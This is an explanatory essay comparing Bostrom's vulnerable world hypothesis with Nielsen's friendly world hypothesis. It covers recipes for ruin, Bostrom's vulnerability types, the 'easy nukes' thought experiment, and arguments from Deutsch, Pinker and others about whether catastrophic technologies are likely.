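# Friendly and vulnerable worlds: whether recipes for ruin are possible, and what follows for existential risk

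## What the question asks: recipes for ruin, vulnerable worlds and friendly worlds

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. People who study such risks disagree widely about how large they are, and much of the disagreement goes back to a general question about technology. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks, roughly, whether enough scientific understanding will lead people to inexpensive, easy-to-follow recipes for building catastrophic technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named and defined a pessimistic view of where discovery leads in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and Nielsen contrasted it with a "friendly world hypothesis".

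Nielsen calls the choice between the two a crux, meaning that someone who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion in a wider disagreement. For most of his life he held that science is on balance good, and that society should pursue it aggressively and restrict only the plainly harmful applications. Governments ban leaded petrol and asbestos, for example, but not the basic research behind them. That policy makes sense if the worst discoveries are about as bad as asbestos, because the harm builds up slowly enough for people to notice it and pass laws. It makes much less sense if one discovery could do irreversible damage before anyone had time to legislate, because restrictions would then have to fall on the research that leads to the discovery. Nielsen (2023) made the same distinction in a workshop talk a few weeks earlier, *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*.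 He said that people who think such technologies will never turn up may find existing governance sufficient, while people who think they may turn up need something stronger than correcting harms after they occur.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) says he had expected people to have an instinctive yes or no answer to whether recipes for ruin are possible. Some instead preferred not to consider the question, and so kept the friendly assumption without having to argue for it. Among those who did answer, he found that the people who worry about existential risk from science and technology are also the ones who think such recipes likely. He attributes this to training, because physicists and chemists, unlike most economists, have seen how much power is hidden in matter. This is his impression from conversations, not a survey result, and the link could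 run the other way, with people who already worry finding the recipes easier to believe in.

### What counts as a recipe for ruin

The phrase "recipe for ruin" comes from Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, where he imagines putting questions to an all-knowing oracle. Is there a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager build a device that destroys the world, with $10,000 and a month's work, and without arousing any security concerns? If not, what is the least it would cost? People often confuse whether nature permits such a recipe with whether any human or machine can find it, and imagining an oracle keeps the two questions separate. A recipe could exist and stay unknown forever. Nielsen expects that most possible technologies will never be discovered, because the number of ways to arrange matter and information is exponentially large.

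Nielsen's fuller definition of a recipe for ruin, from 2024, is a simple, inexpensive, easy-to-follow procedure that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could carry out, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. Without the cost condition, the hydrogen bomb would qualify, though only states have ever built one, and without the harm condition, arson would too. Nielsen counts neither nuclear bombs nor fire as recipes for ruin, although he sees some resemblance in both, and he knows of no actual recipe today.

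Whether a procedure is a recipe for ruin depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics. A pathogen that would devastate a population with no immunity may do little to one that has it. The order of invention also matters, since long-range nuclear missiles are a different sort of threat in a world that built an effective missile shield first. Nielsen uses the term "dominant recipes for ruin" for those that remain extremely hard to defend against no matter what protective technologies exist. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the surface of the Earth, which he thinks is logically possible but implausible. The only protection against it would be never to develop the science that leads to it.

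### The vulnerable world hypothesis, clause by clause

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and asks whether the urn contains a black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His formal statement is more careful than this comparison.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if "technological development continues", civilisation will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He counts scientific ideas, organisational techniques and ideologies as technology, along with machines. The word "set" allows for a danger that arises from several inventions together, each tolerable by itself. He gives no date for attaining these capabilities and no number for "extremely likely".

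That condition is Bostrom's name for the way the world is now governed, and it has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
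- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, for money, power, status or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states. Bostrom also uses it for states' inability to fully control what individuals do. Every well-run state forbids murder and tries to prevent it, but murders still happen. Societies survive these failures because one murderer can do only limited damage.

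Because of the exception, someone can accept the hypothesis without expecting doom. A world that contains a black ball could survive by changing its institutions enough, which Bostrom calls stabilisation. Vulnerability can also end by itself. It begins when people discover the dangerous capability, and ends if defences against it become affordable or people lose the capability.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP lasting over a decade. World population is now 8.2 billion according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), or 8.3 billion according to Chamie's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026), so the first threshold is about 1.23 to 1.25 billion deaths. Bostrom notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share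 of humanity that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and world GDP recovered most of that loss within a few years.

This bar is high by any modern standard but well short of extinction. Bostrom chose it because he wants to know when the consequences of staying in the default condition would outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. The ways of leaving it include mass surveillance and something close to world government. He argues that even people who are highly suspicious of surveillance would presumably want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

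He also states a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, or x-VWH, which says that some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent blighting of its potential. Extinction would also meet the ordinary hypothesis's threshold, but a catastrophe that meets that threshold need not be existential. After 1.25 billion deaths, some seven billion people would still be alive, and they might well recover. An argument that makes the ordinary hypothesis credible may therefore give little support to the strict one, and the two are easy to confuse in debates about existential risk.

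### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation into four types.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from common materials |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it | A nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation |
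| Type-2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people with no bad intentions set off the disaster | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" |

Recipes for ruin mostly fall under what Bostrom calls Type-1 vulnerabilities, though the fit is not exact. A vulnerability is Type-1 if it is either extremely easy to do a moderate amount of harm or moderately easy to do an extreme amount. An example of the first kind would be a bomb that anyone could build and that destroys a city. No single bomb would devastate civilisation, but hundreds of people acting independently might each destroy a city. An example of the second kind would be a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that kills billions from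 a single release, so only one group would need to succeed. Nielsen's phrase "recipe for ruin" suits the pathogen better, because a single use does the damage, whereas the bomb would be ruinous only if many people used it.

A recipe might also belong to Type-0 if people followed it without knowing what it would do. Bostrom remarks that Type-0 is in a sense the limiting case of Type-1, where devastation needs no ill-intentioned people. But he reserves Type-0 for bad luck, as opposed to failures of coordination. If the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. If the atmosphere had then caught fire, nobody would have intended it, but rivalry would have been much of the cause, so Bostrom would class it as a Type-2a vulnerability. In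 a clear Type-0 case, the people in charge would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, and would simply be wrong about the risk.

Neither Type-2 vulnerability requires a cheap or easy means of destruction. The superpowers' nuclear arsenals, which peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, cost trillions of dollars, and a first strike with such weapons could clear Bostrom's threshold without any recipe for ruin. In the climate example, no single actor has the power to destroy much. So a world without recipes for ruin could still be vulnerable, since states could have reasons to fight a catastrophic war even if there were no cheap route to mass destruction. Nielsen's question therefore matters much more for disputes about existential risk from individuals and small groups than for disputes about risk from governments.

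### The friendly world hypothesis

Nielsen's friendly world hypothesis is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make it "near-inevitable that civilization will be extinguished", even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He calls it a "(very rough) converse" of Bostrom's claim and says he is unsure how best to word it.

A little notation makes the roughness visible. Let A(h, q) stand for the event that humanity at some point attains capabilities which, in the default condition, bring about harm of at least size h with probability at least q. Then:

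- The vulnerable world hypothesis is that A(devastation, extremely likely) will happen if development continues.
- Its strict negation is that A(devastation, extremely likely) will not happen even though development continues.
- The friendly world hypothesis is that A(end of civilisation, near-inevitable) has an extremely small probability.

The friendly claim differs from the negation in the size of the harm, since a catastrophe that kills 15 per cent of humanity need not extinguish civilisation. It also differs in how certain the harm must be once the capabilities exist, and it is a claim about odds, whereas the negation is a flat denial. Nielsen's "extremely unlikely" describes the chance of attaining the capabilities, whereas Bostrom's "extremely likely" describes the devastation once they exist.

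Some possible worlds fit neither hypothesis. Suppose nature contains one cheap pathogen that would almost certainly end civilisation, and nothing else of the kind. Suppose too that a universal defence is possible, and that which of the two people find first depends on which research happens to get funded, with a one in three chance that it is the pathogen. If "will be attained" means more than a lucky guess, nobody in that world could truthfully assert the vulnerable world hypothesis. They couldn't truthfully assert the friendly one either, because one in three is far from extremely unlikely.

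A world can also fit both hypotheses. Suppose continued development makes a war that kills a fifth of humanity nearly certain, but the survivors rebuild and nothing worse is within reach. Bostrom's hypothesis is true in that world because the death toll exceeds his threshold, and Nielsen's is true because civilisation continues. Much of the apparent opposition between the two depends on applying the same level of harm to both. If one side of a debate means a billion deaths and the other means extinction, they can argue for a long time without really disagreeing.

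Nielsen considered using the plain negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, which would have meant that exactly one of the two had to be true. He regards that as a minor benefit, and decided against the negation because it is too weak to deserve the name "friendly". It would be consistent with a technology that gave humanity a 60 per cent chance of losing a billion people, provided that 60 per cent falls short of "extremely likely". He preferred to state a position that is interesting in its own right and to treat everything between it and Bostrom's as a continuum. That seems the right choice, but it means that evidence against one hypothesis is not automatically evidence for the other.

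Time complicates the comparison further, because neither definition has a time limit. A steady risk of 1 per cent a year leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a millennium. A hazard that is not "extremely likely" in any given decade becomes so if the period of vulnerability lasts long enough, so whether a world counts as vulnerable can depend on how soon that period ends.

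Nielsen admits that no experiment could decide between the hypotheses in the ordinary way, because they cover all future technologies and not just present or foreseeable ones. The invention of a cheap world-ending device would be strong evidence against the friendly view, but it would not show that the world's end was nearly inevitable. No number of harmless discoveries could prove the friendly view. People can still judge each hypothesis more or less plausible as they learn more about nature and one another. Bostrom does not try to prove his hypothesis. He regards it as open, but says the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

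### How the idea developed

The worry is much older than the name. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) wrote that technological progress now had to happen in an environment "both undersized and underorganized". He argued that people had absorbed faster change in the past by spreading their activities over more territory, which was no longer possible when technologies could affect the whole Earth. He was thinking mainly of nuclear weapons and control of the climate, but he thought the danger lay in technological power itself, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to separate them. He expected no cure, only a long series of small, correct decisions. In 1978 the astronomer Carl Sagan responded to a larger version of the same fear. Some scientists had suggested that we might see no alien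 civilisations because they all destroy themselves early on, and Sagan thought "such despair is quite premature".

Around the turn of the century, fear of mass destruction shifted from states towards small groups. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of people who had knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials, and he called for giving up some lines of research. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), put the odds of civilisation surviving to 2100 at no better than even, partly because of what a few people might do with biotechnology, by malice or mistake. Bostrom circulated his paper as a working draft in 2018 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019. He mainly made the idea more precise, with a definition,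 a threshold of harm, and the observation that individuals with a cheap weapon are only one of several ways for a world to be vulnerable.

Nielsen's essays, written from 2023 to 2026, supplied the opposing hypothesis and the vocabulary of recipes, but they also blurred the meaning of the older term "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, equates that hypothesis with the existence of a cheap, easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than, say, 90 per cent of it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks.) At today's population, 90 per cent is about 7.5 billion deaths, six times Bostrom's threshold. Nielsen's definition also leaves out every vulnerability that is expensive to exploit or needs a state. In a postscript two months later, he conceded that his was a "more extreme variation"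 and that Bostrom's hypothesis requires no cheap recipe. The difference matters because an argument that refutes the narrow claim may not refute the broad one. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, uses the narrow sense again, then suggests that it would be better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true.

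## The case that the world is vulnerable

Bostrom takes one real discovery and works out what would have happened if physics had made it easy to misuse. Nielsen asks what else may remain undiscovered, and why people would be likely to find it.

### The urn

Most of the balls drawn so far from Bostrom's urn of inventions are white (beneficial), and the rest are shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed blessings). He thinks the overall effect has been overwhelmingly good. World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and in the last two centuries incomes and life expectancy have risen too. Nobody has drawn a black ball. The nearest cases he finds are local, such as Easter Island, whose people by one account cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Inventions from other societies have been deadlier, and he suggests European seafaring could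 count as a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia.

Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck. People draw balls without knowing their colour, and they cannot put one back, because nobody can un-invent anything. If there is a black ball and research continues, he writes, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". A long run of white balls might just mean that the urn is full of them, so the claim about luck needs some defence. Bostrom defends it with an alternative history he calls "easy nukes".

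### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way.

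Szilard sees at once that nobody else must find out. But other physicists are bound to have the same idea, so he has to persuade them to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret to the people best able to use it. (The real Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about fission and had some success, but several wanted their papers in journals or thought openness was sacred to science.) Meanwhile physics advances, and an idea that took a genius in 1933 soon comes within reach of any inventive science student.

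Suppose Szilard then gets Albert Einstein to help him warn President Roosevelt, as he did in real life, and the government bans all nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It has to defend the ban in Congress and the courts without explaining its purpose. It closes university physics departments, which leaves many clever people with a grievance and plenty of time to guess what the danger is. Some guess correctly. A few of those tell colleagues to show that they know, and someone who opposes the ban publishes the secret on principle, as happened in 1979 with the hydrogen bomb. The American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the bomb that year, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, because the article's author believed that secrecy shielded the nuclear establishment. Even if nobody in the United States talks, scientists elsewhere make the discovery independently.

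The more people know a secret, the more likely it is to leak. If *n* people know it, and each has an independent chance *p* of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent for a hundred people and over 99 per cent for five hundred. Bostrom adds that the person who publishes need not be malicious. When many people can each act alone and their judgements differ, the most mistaken judgement decides what happens, an effect he and his co-authors named the unilateralist's curse.

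Very little information may have to leak for others to work out how to build a dangerous technology. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it. McPhee printed the remark, and Nielsen reports that it prompted at least two people to come up with plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because fissile material is still hard to get. The internet makes dangerous information even harder to contain. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, imagine researchers publishing a new technique in synthetic biology and a blogger explaining two days later how anybody could use it for mass destruction.

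Bostrom concedes a weakness in the evidence on secrecy. The known attempts by scientists to censor themselves look half-hearted and ineffectual, but a successful attempt might never appear in the public record. Secrecy could therefore be less hopeless than the known failures suggest.

Once the secret is out, the government can only try to control the ingredients. No civilisation can give up metal. The authorities could ban glass and seize batteries and magnets, and after a few explosions they would probably have the public support to try, but people would have hidden batteries by then, and broken glass would lie around for decades. Controls on fissile material work because few facilities can produce it, whereas a control on glass would have to cover every house and rubbish tip. Nihilists, extortionists and people curious about the result would destroy many cities.

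In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity. Police raids are constant, and the penalty for owning banned materials may be execution on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to assemble another bomb. Even then, survivors would remember the method or their descendants would rediscover it, and they could use it again as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generate an electric current.

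The story is meant to show how much people's good sense contributed to the real outcome. After the real American government took in Szilard and Einstein's warning, it built the bomb as fast as it could and dropped it on two cities. The Soviet Union had its own bomb four years later, and without its spies would have needed only another year or two. Treaties and anti-proliferation work have since helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, and no non-state group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon. Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". Prudence helped only because the key ingredient was scarce, a fact of nature that nobody chose and nobody knew when Szilard took his walk.

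Bostrom also considers a milder variant, in which a team of five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes after a year's work. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would quite amount to a civilisational vulnerability. So bombs would have had to be much easier to make than they are to create such a vulnerability, at least if each bomb destroys only one city. The margin of safety would be smaller for a weapon that spreads by itself.

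### What made the bomb hard to build

Nielsen found that the energy nuclear weapons release does not explain why they are expensive. A kilotonne, the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, is about 4.2 trillion joules, or 1.16 million kilowatt-hours. At a wholesale electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $58,000. Nielsen gives the figure as "on the order of $50,000". At the same price, the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, about 15 kilotonnes, would cost less than $900,000.

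Real weapons can be cheaper than that. The American B83 bomb, with a yield of up to 1.2 megatonnes, cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including research and testing but not operations after deployment. Nielsen calculates that this is about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. A bomb can cost less than the same amount of energy bought as electricity because its energy is already stored in atomic nuclei, and the builder pays only for the means of releasing it.

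So we can't rely on the price of energy to make mass destruction expensive. But nobody knows a way to turn electricity into a nuclear explosion, and the B83 figure doesn't show what a first bomb costs. The Manhattan Project spent more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars to build the first ones, and the B83's designers could draw on everything that project and its successors had learned and built. The real barriers were knowledge and fissile material. Energy is even less of a barrier for anything that spreads, since a match supplies almost none of the energy in the forest fire it starts.

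### Power that stays hidden until someone understands it

Someone could accept all this and still reply that the bomb turned out to be hard to build, so the next discovery may be hard too. Nielsen's other arguments address that reply.

Nielsen begins with Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War. Leahy called the atomic bomb "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and said, as an expert in explosives, that it would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis and knew the navy's weapons well, though people often quote his remark as a joke about ignorance. Nielsen thinks his reaction was the natural one. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together, very quickly, two inert lumps of material that a person could carry. Someone who doesn't know a good deal of relativity, particle physics and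 the mathematics of branching processes has no reason to expect this to destroy a city, and a few decades earlier almost nobody had suspected that it could.

Nielsen makes the same point about fire. Someone who had never seen it would find it ludicrous to be told of a substance that turns what it touches to black char, keeps itself going, moves at great speed and can consume an area the size of a country. He adds that with much more oxygen in the atmosphere, fire might come close to being a real recipe for ruin, so we may owe our safety from it mostly to chance.

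Leahy's mistake is good evidence that an expert's disbelief should not reassure us much about phenomena nobody yet understands. It is weaker evidence that such phenomena exist, and little evidence of what they would cost to exploit. The bomb Leahy scoffed at was an enormous surprise, but building it took one of the largest industrial projects in history. A recipe for ruin would require another surprise of that size that was also cheap to exploit.

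#### Why "it would have happened already" fails

A common objection is that anything so easy would have happened by accident long ago. Nielsen illustrates it with ice-nine, a fictional form of water from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine, so a single crystal in the sea would freeze every ocean. According to the objection, water molecules in the oceans have been rearranging for billions of years, so if a seed crystal were possible, one would have formed by now.

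Nielsen finds this reassuring about accidents in the near future but not about design, because the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of details. As a rough illustration, the oceans hold about 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules. If each had entered a new arrangement a trillion times a second since the Earth formed, that would make fewer than 10⁷⁶ arrangements. A structure that needs 260 independent yes-or-no details to be right has nearly 2 × 10⁷⁸ possible versions, so blind chance would almost certainly have missed the right one. Someone who understood water well could use theory to pick out the few versions worth trying.

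The atomic bomb is the clearest example. None formed by accident in Earth's 4.5 billion years, but physicists exploded one twelve years after Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nielsen doesn't think easy nuclear weapons or an ice-nine are likely. He argues that dangerous weapons generally come from understanding that directs a search, so the absence of accidents is little evidence against them. That absence is stronger evidence against danger from simple processes that occur constantly in nature, and it weakens as a recipe depends more on purified materials, unusual conditions or a long list of exact steps. But a long list of exact steps also makes a recipe harder for a non-expert to follow, so the dangerous recipes are those that are hard to find but easy to carry out.

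Some people might look for such cases without wanting to use them. Nielsen says that he, as a scientist, is tempted to find out whether there is an easy way to make antimatter or nuclear weapons, and he quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on "the glitter of nuclear weapons". Nielsen advises resisting this temptation.

#### A planet of magnesium sand

As far as anyone knows, "easy nukes" requires different laws of physics, so Nielsen sketches a world that could be vulnerable under the laws we have. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand is grains of magnesium, each with a thin, inert skin of magnesium oxide that formed when the air held a little oxygen. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. Then one of them learns enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium catches through its oxide skin and burns so hot that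 it strips oxygen from the surrounding carbon dioxide (2Mg + CO₂ → 2MgO + C). This reaction sustains the fire, which spreads from grain to grain across the planet.

The inhabitants have no reason to suspect any of this until they learn the chemistry, and after that anyone can start the fire. Nielsen asks whether Earth has a similar danger that we haven't discovered.

He admits that he made only a few basic checks on how magnesium oxidises and burns, and never did the detailed calculations. The sketch also has to assume that no lightning bolt or meteorite lit the sand in the long ages before anyone studied it. This is the objection about accidents again, and it is stronger here because hot sparks are ordinary. If the details hold up, the example shows that a hidden, trivial and ruinous recipe is consistent with real chemistry. It doesn't show how often planets are like that, or whether ours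 is. Earth's surface is mostly made of things that have already burned or will not burn, and people have known about fire for a very long time.

#### Why people would keep looking

If such recipes exist, Nielsen doesn't believe people can avoid them by studying only what is useful, because deep understanding can be used for both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern molecular biology, materials science and semiconductors, and also to nuclear weapons. Physicists in the 1920s could not have gained the knowledge behind the useful applications without also gaining the knowledge behind the weapons. Von Neumann similarly held that nobody can separate useful techniques from harmful ones, but Nielsen thinks the difficulty arises earlier, in the knowledge those techniques depend on.

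Nielsen gives an example from biology of how beneficial and dangerous knowledge overlap. Some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. To improve these therapies, researchers have to learn how a virus infects human cells, evades the immune system and causes lethal side effects. Someone who can weaken those properties can very often strengthen them too. Medicine therefore gives researchers an incentive to acquire the dangerous knowledge, and outlawing weapons does not remove that incentive.

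I would not follow the argument further than that, and Nielsen's examples don't require it.

The same knowledge of viruses helps people design vaccines, and the argument does not show that harmful uses must become cheap or develop faster than protective ones.

### Recipes with no defence

Protective inventions would be little help against what Nielsen calls dominant recipes for ruin. Besides the cheap black hole, he names "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they find around them. It seems plausible to him that a version could be easy to make and hard to stop, and he thinks the only good protection might be to prevent anyone from developing it. Bostrom also allows for vulnerabilities in which destruction keeps its advantage even at technological maturity, the point where people control nature about as well as they ever could.

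Whether any dominant recipe exists is disputed. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author doubted that any technology is incompatible with civilisation in every context, and argued that relative cost is what matters. If a virus costs $5 per infection, a vaccine at $1 a dose might be a sufficient antidote. A critic replied that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. A protective technology may have to work everywhere and all the time to stop a dangerous one that someone may need to use only once, in one place. This objection holds even if no recipe is dominant, because an ordinary recipe can do its damage after a defence is invented but before it reaches every country.

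### Why the case is hard to prove

Szilard and Einstein did not go to Roosevelt with an intuition. As Nielsen points out, they could say which materials would undergo fission and how the reaction would run away. People who warn of recipes for ruin have nothing comparable to offer, and Nielsen gives three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes. Nielsen first stated them about the risk from artificial superintelligence:

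- The most direct way to show that a catastrophe is possible is to describe in detail how to cause it, and a convincing description would itself create the danger.
- A strong enough argument would change what people do, and so help to prevent the catastrophe it predicts. If someone had proved in 1940 that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb.
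- If people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, then finding that route does not take superhuman intelligence. A concrete example therefore can't show what a superintelligent system might discover.

The last of these applies only loosely to recipes for ruin in general, where the equivalent problem is that nobody can give an example of a discovery that hasn't been made. The first has affected Nielsen's own work. When he published the text of a 2026 talk, he removed a section on particular pandemic viruses, although all of it was public knowledge. He remarked that critics call such warnings vague if they leave out the details and irresponsible if they include them.

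These are good reasons not to expect a proof, but they don't support the conclusion because, as Nielsen himself says, they would apply equally if no recipe for ruin existed. They also don't rule out all evidence, since scientists can sometimes describe how something would cause harm without explaining how to make it. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might escape immune defences, did this in the journal *Science* and gave up their own work towards making them.

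### From possible to likely

The urn shows what follows if there is a black ball, and "easy nukes" shows what one would be like, but neither is evidence that the urn contains one. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, noted that Bostrom never claims our world is in fact vulnerable. He also worried that extreme imagined cases are a poor guide to policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. These points don't defeat Bostrom's stated position, which leaves the hypothesis open and rejects only confidence that it is false. To defend that position, he needs only to show that there is no good argument against the possibility of a black ball, and the story of the bomb makes such an argument hard to find.

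Nielsen goes further. In 2024 he wrote that people are likely to discover recipes for ruin one day if science continues under present institutions, and in 2026 he called it "very likely" that superintelligent AI would find them. He declines to argue this in detail because, he says, that would mean conveying an entire scientific culture. His examples support the claim that recipes could exist and that we might not foresee them. But his claim that their discovery is likely rests on his sense of how much about nature is still undiscovered, and he gives readers who lack that sense little reason to share it.

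Even if the urn contains a black ball, we may not draw it. If a fraction *f* of the balls is black and people draw *n* at random, the chance of at least one black ball is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. After 100,000 draws, that is about 10 per cent if one ball in a million is black and over 99.99 per cent if one in ten thousand is, but nobody knows the fraction. Nielsen himself thinks that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long people explore. If he is right, a black ball could stay in the urn forever.

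Bostrom knows that the simple urn is misleading and suggests several changes. The balls could have textures that give clues to their colour. For instance, physicists can already tell that using lasers to enrich uranium would make bomb material easier to produce. Bostrom would discourage that research, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for the danger. Differential technological development, which favours protective inventions over dangerous ones, depends on such clues. A commenter on Bostrom's paper proposed that drawing certain white balls could also lighten the colour of those still in the urn. For example, a century of medical advances has made a man-made pandemic less dangerous than it would once have been.

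Both changes weaken the impression that disaster is only a matter of time. Bostrom's other changes strengthen it. He ties some balls together with string, so that pulling out a harmless one drags others along, as happens with dual-use knowledge. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of people reaching in for money, glory and citations. One researcher may feel a suspicious texture and let go, but that only delays the draw if someone else is willing to take the ball. Bostrom thinks even a month's delay can be worthwhile when a defence is on the way.

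With these repairs, whether a black ball in the urn comes out depends on how early people can recognise it and whether they can all leave it alone, so the analogy no longer supports a flat prediction that it will. If they could do this under today's weak global governance, the vulnerable world hypothesis would be false even with a black ball in the urn. If they could do it only with much stronger institutions, the hypothesis could still be true, because it makes an exception for a world that has them.

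## The case that the world is friendly by default

Few people defend the friendly world hypothesis by name, but several believe much of what it claims. The physicist David Deutsch thinks growing knowledge protects people even from dangers they haven't foreseen. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that people who want mass destruction are able to bring it about. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that dangerous technologies have antidotes and that free societies find them sooner than controlled ones. Nielsen also offers the argument that institutions adapt as dangers grow, though he doesn't accept it in the end. This section combines these arguments into one case for Nielsen's hypothesis, which none of these writers does, and Deutsch would object to stating its conclusion as a probability.

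### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A world could be safe from recipes for ruin for quite different reasons:

- No recipes exist, because nature contains no cheap, easy way to do catastrophic damage.
- Recipes exist, but nobody finds them, or nobody manages to use them.
- People find recipes, but defences are ready in time.

None of the three writers, Deutsch, Pinker and Tabarrok, claims that recipes for ruin don't exist. Tabarrok comes closest when he doubts that any technology is incompatible with civilisation in every context, but even if he is right, that would rule out only dominant recipes. A deadly virus that is cheap to make is still a recipe for ruin if its vaccine is thirty years away. Pinker argues mainly that would-be destroyers will fail, while Deutsch, Tabarrok and the argument about institutions adapting rely on defences.

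Different evidence counts against each of these claims. Discovering a pathogen that is cheap to make and could kill billions would refute the claim that no recipes for ruin exist, but Pinker could still say that nobody will manage to release it, and Deutsch could still expect a vaccine.

The claims also reinforce one another, but only to a limited extent. For a recipe to end civilisation, it has to exist, somebody has to find it, somebody has to use it, and the defences have to fail. If each step has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. Nielsen's hypothesis requires that chance to be extremely small. For it to be below one in a thousand with four equally likely steps, each would need a probability under about 18 per cent. The case for a friendly world therefore needs at least one very strong argument, or several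 fairly strong ones that don't all fail in the same circumstances.

### Knowledge as protection

Deutsch uses "optimism" in an unusual sense, to mean that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge. He sets this out in *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He offers it as an explanation of failure and doesn't predict that people will succeed. When people try to improve something and fail, he argues, it is because they "did not know enough, in time", not because a law forbids progress. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that the missing knowledge is attainable by reason and science.

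When Joseph Walker asked Deutsch about the vulnerable world hypothesis in *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch rejected both Bostrom's argument and his conclusion. His main objection is that every white ball people take out of the urn reduces the number of black ones, because a civilisation that understands more can recover from more disasters. He also thinks fundamental knowledge gives wider protection than research aimed at a particular threat, since nobody can aim research at a threat nobody has thought of. Similarly, a search for new sources of electricity in 1900 would not have started with the uranium atom.

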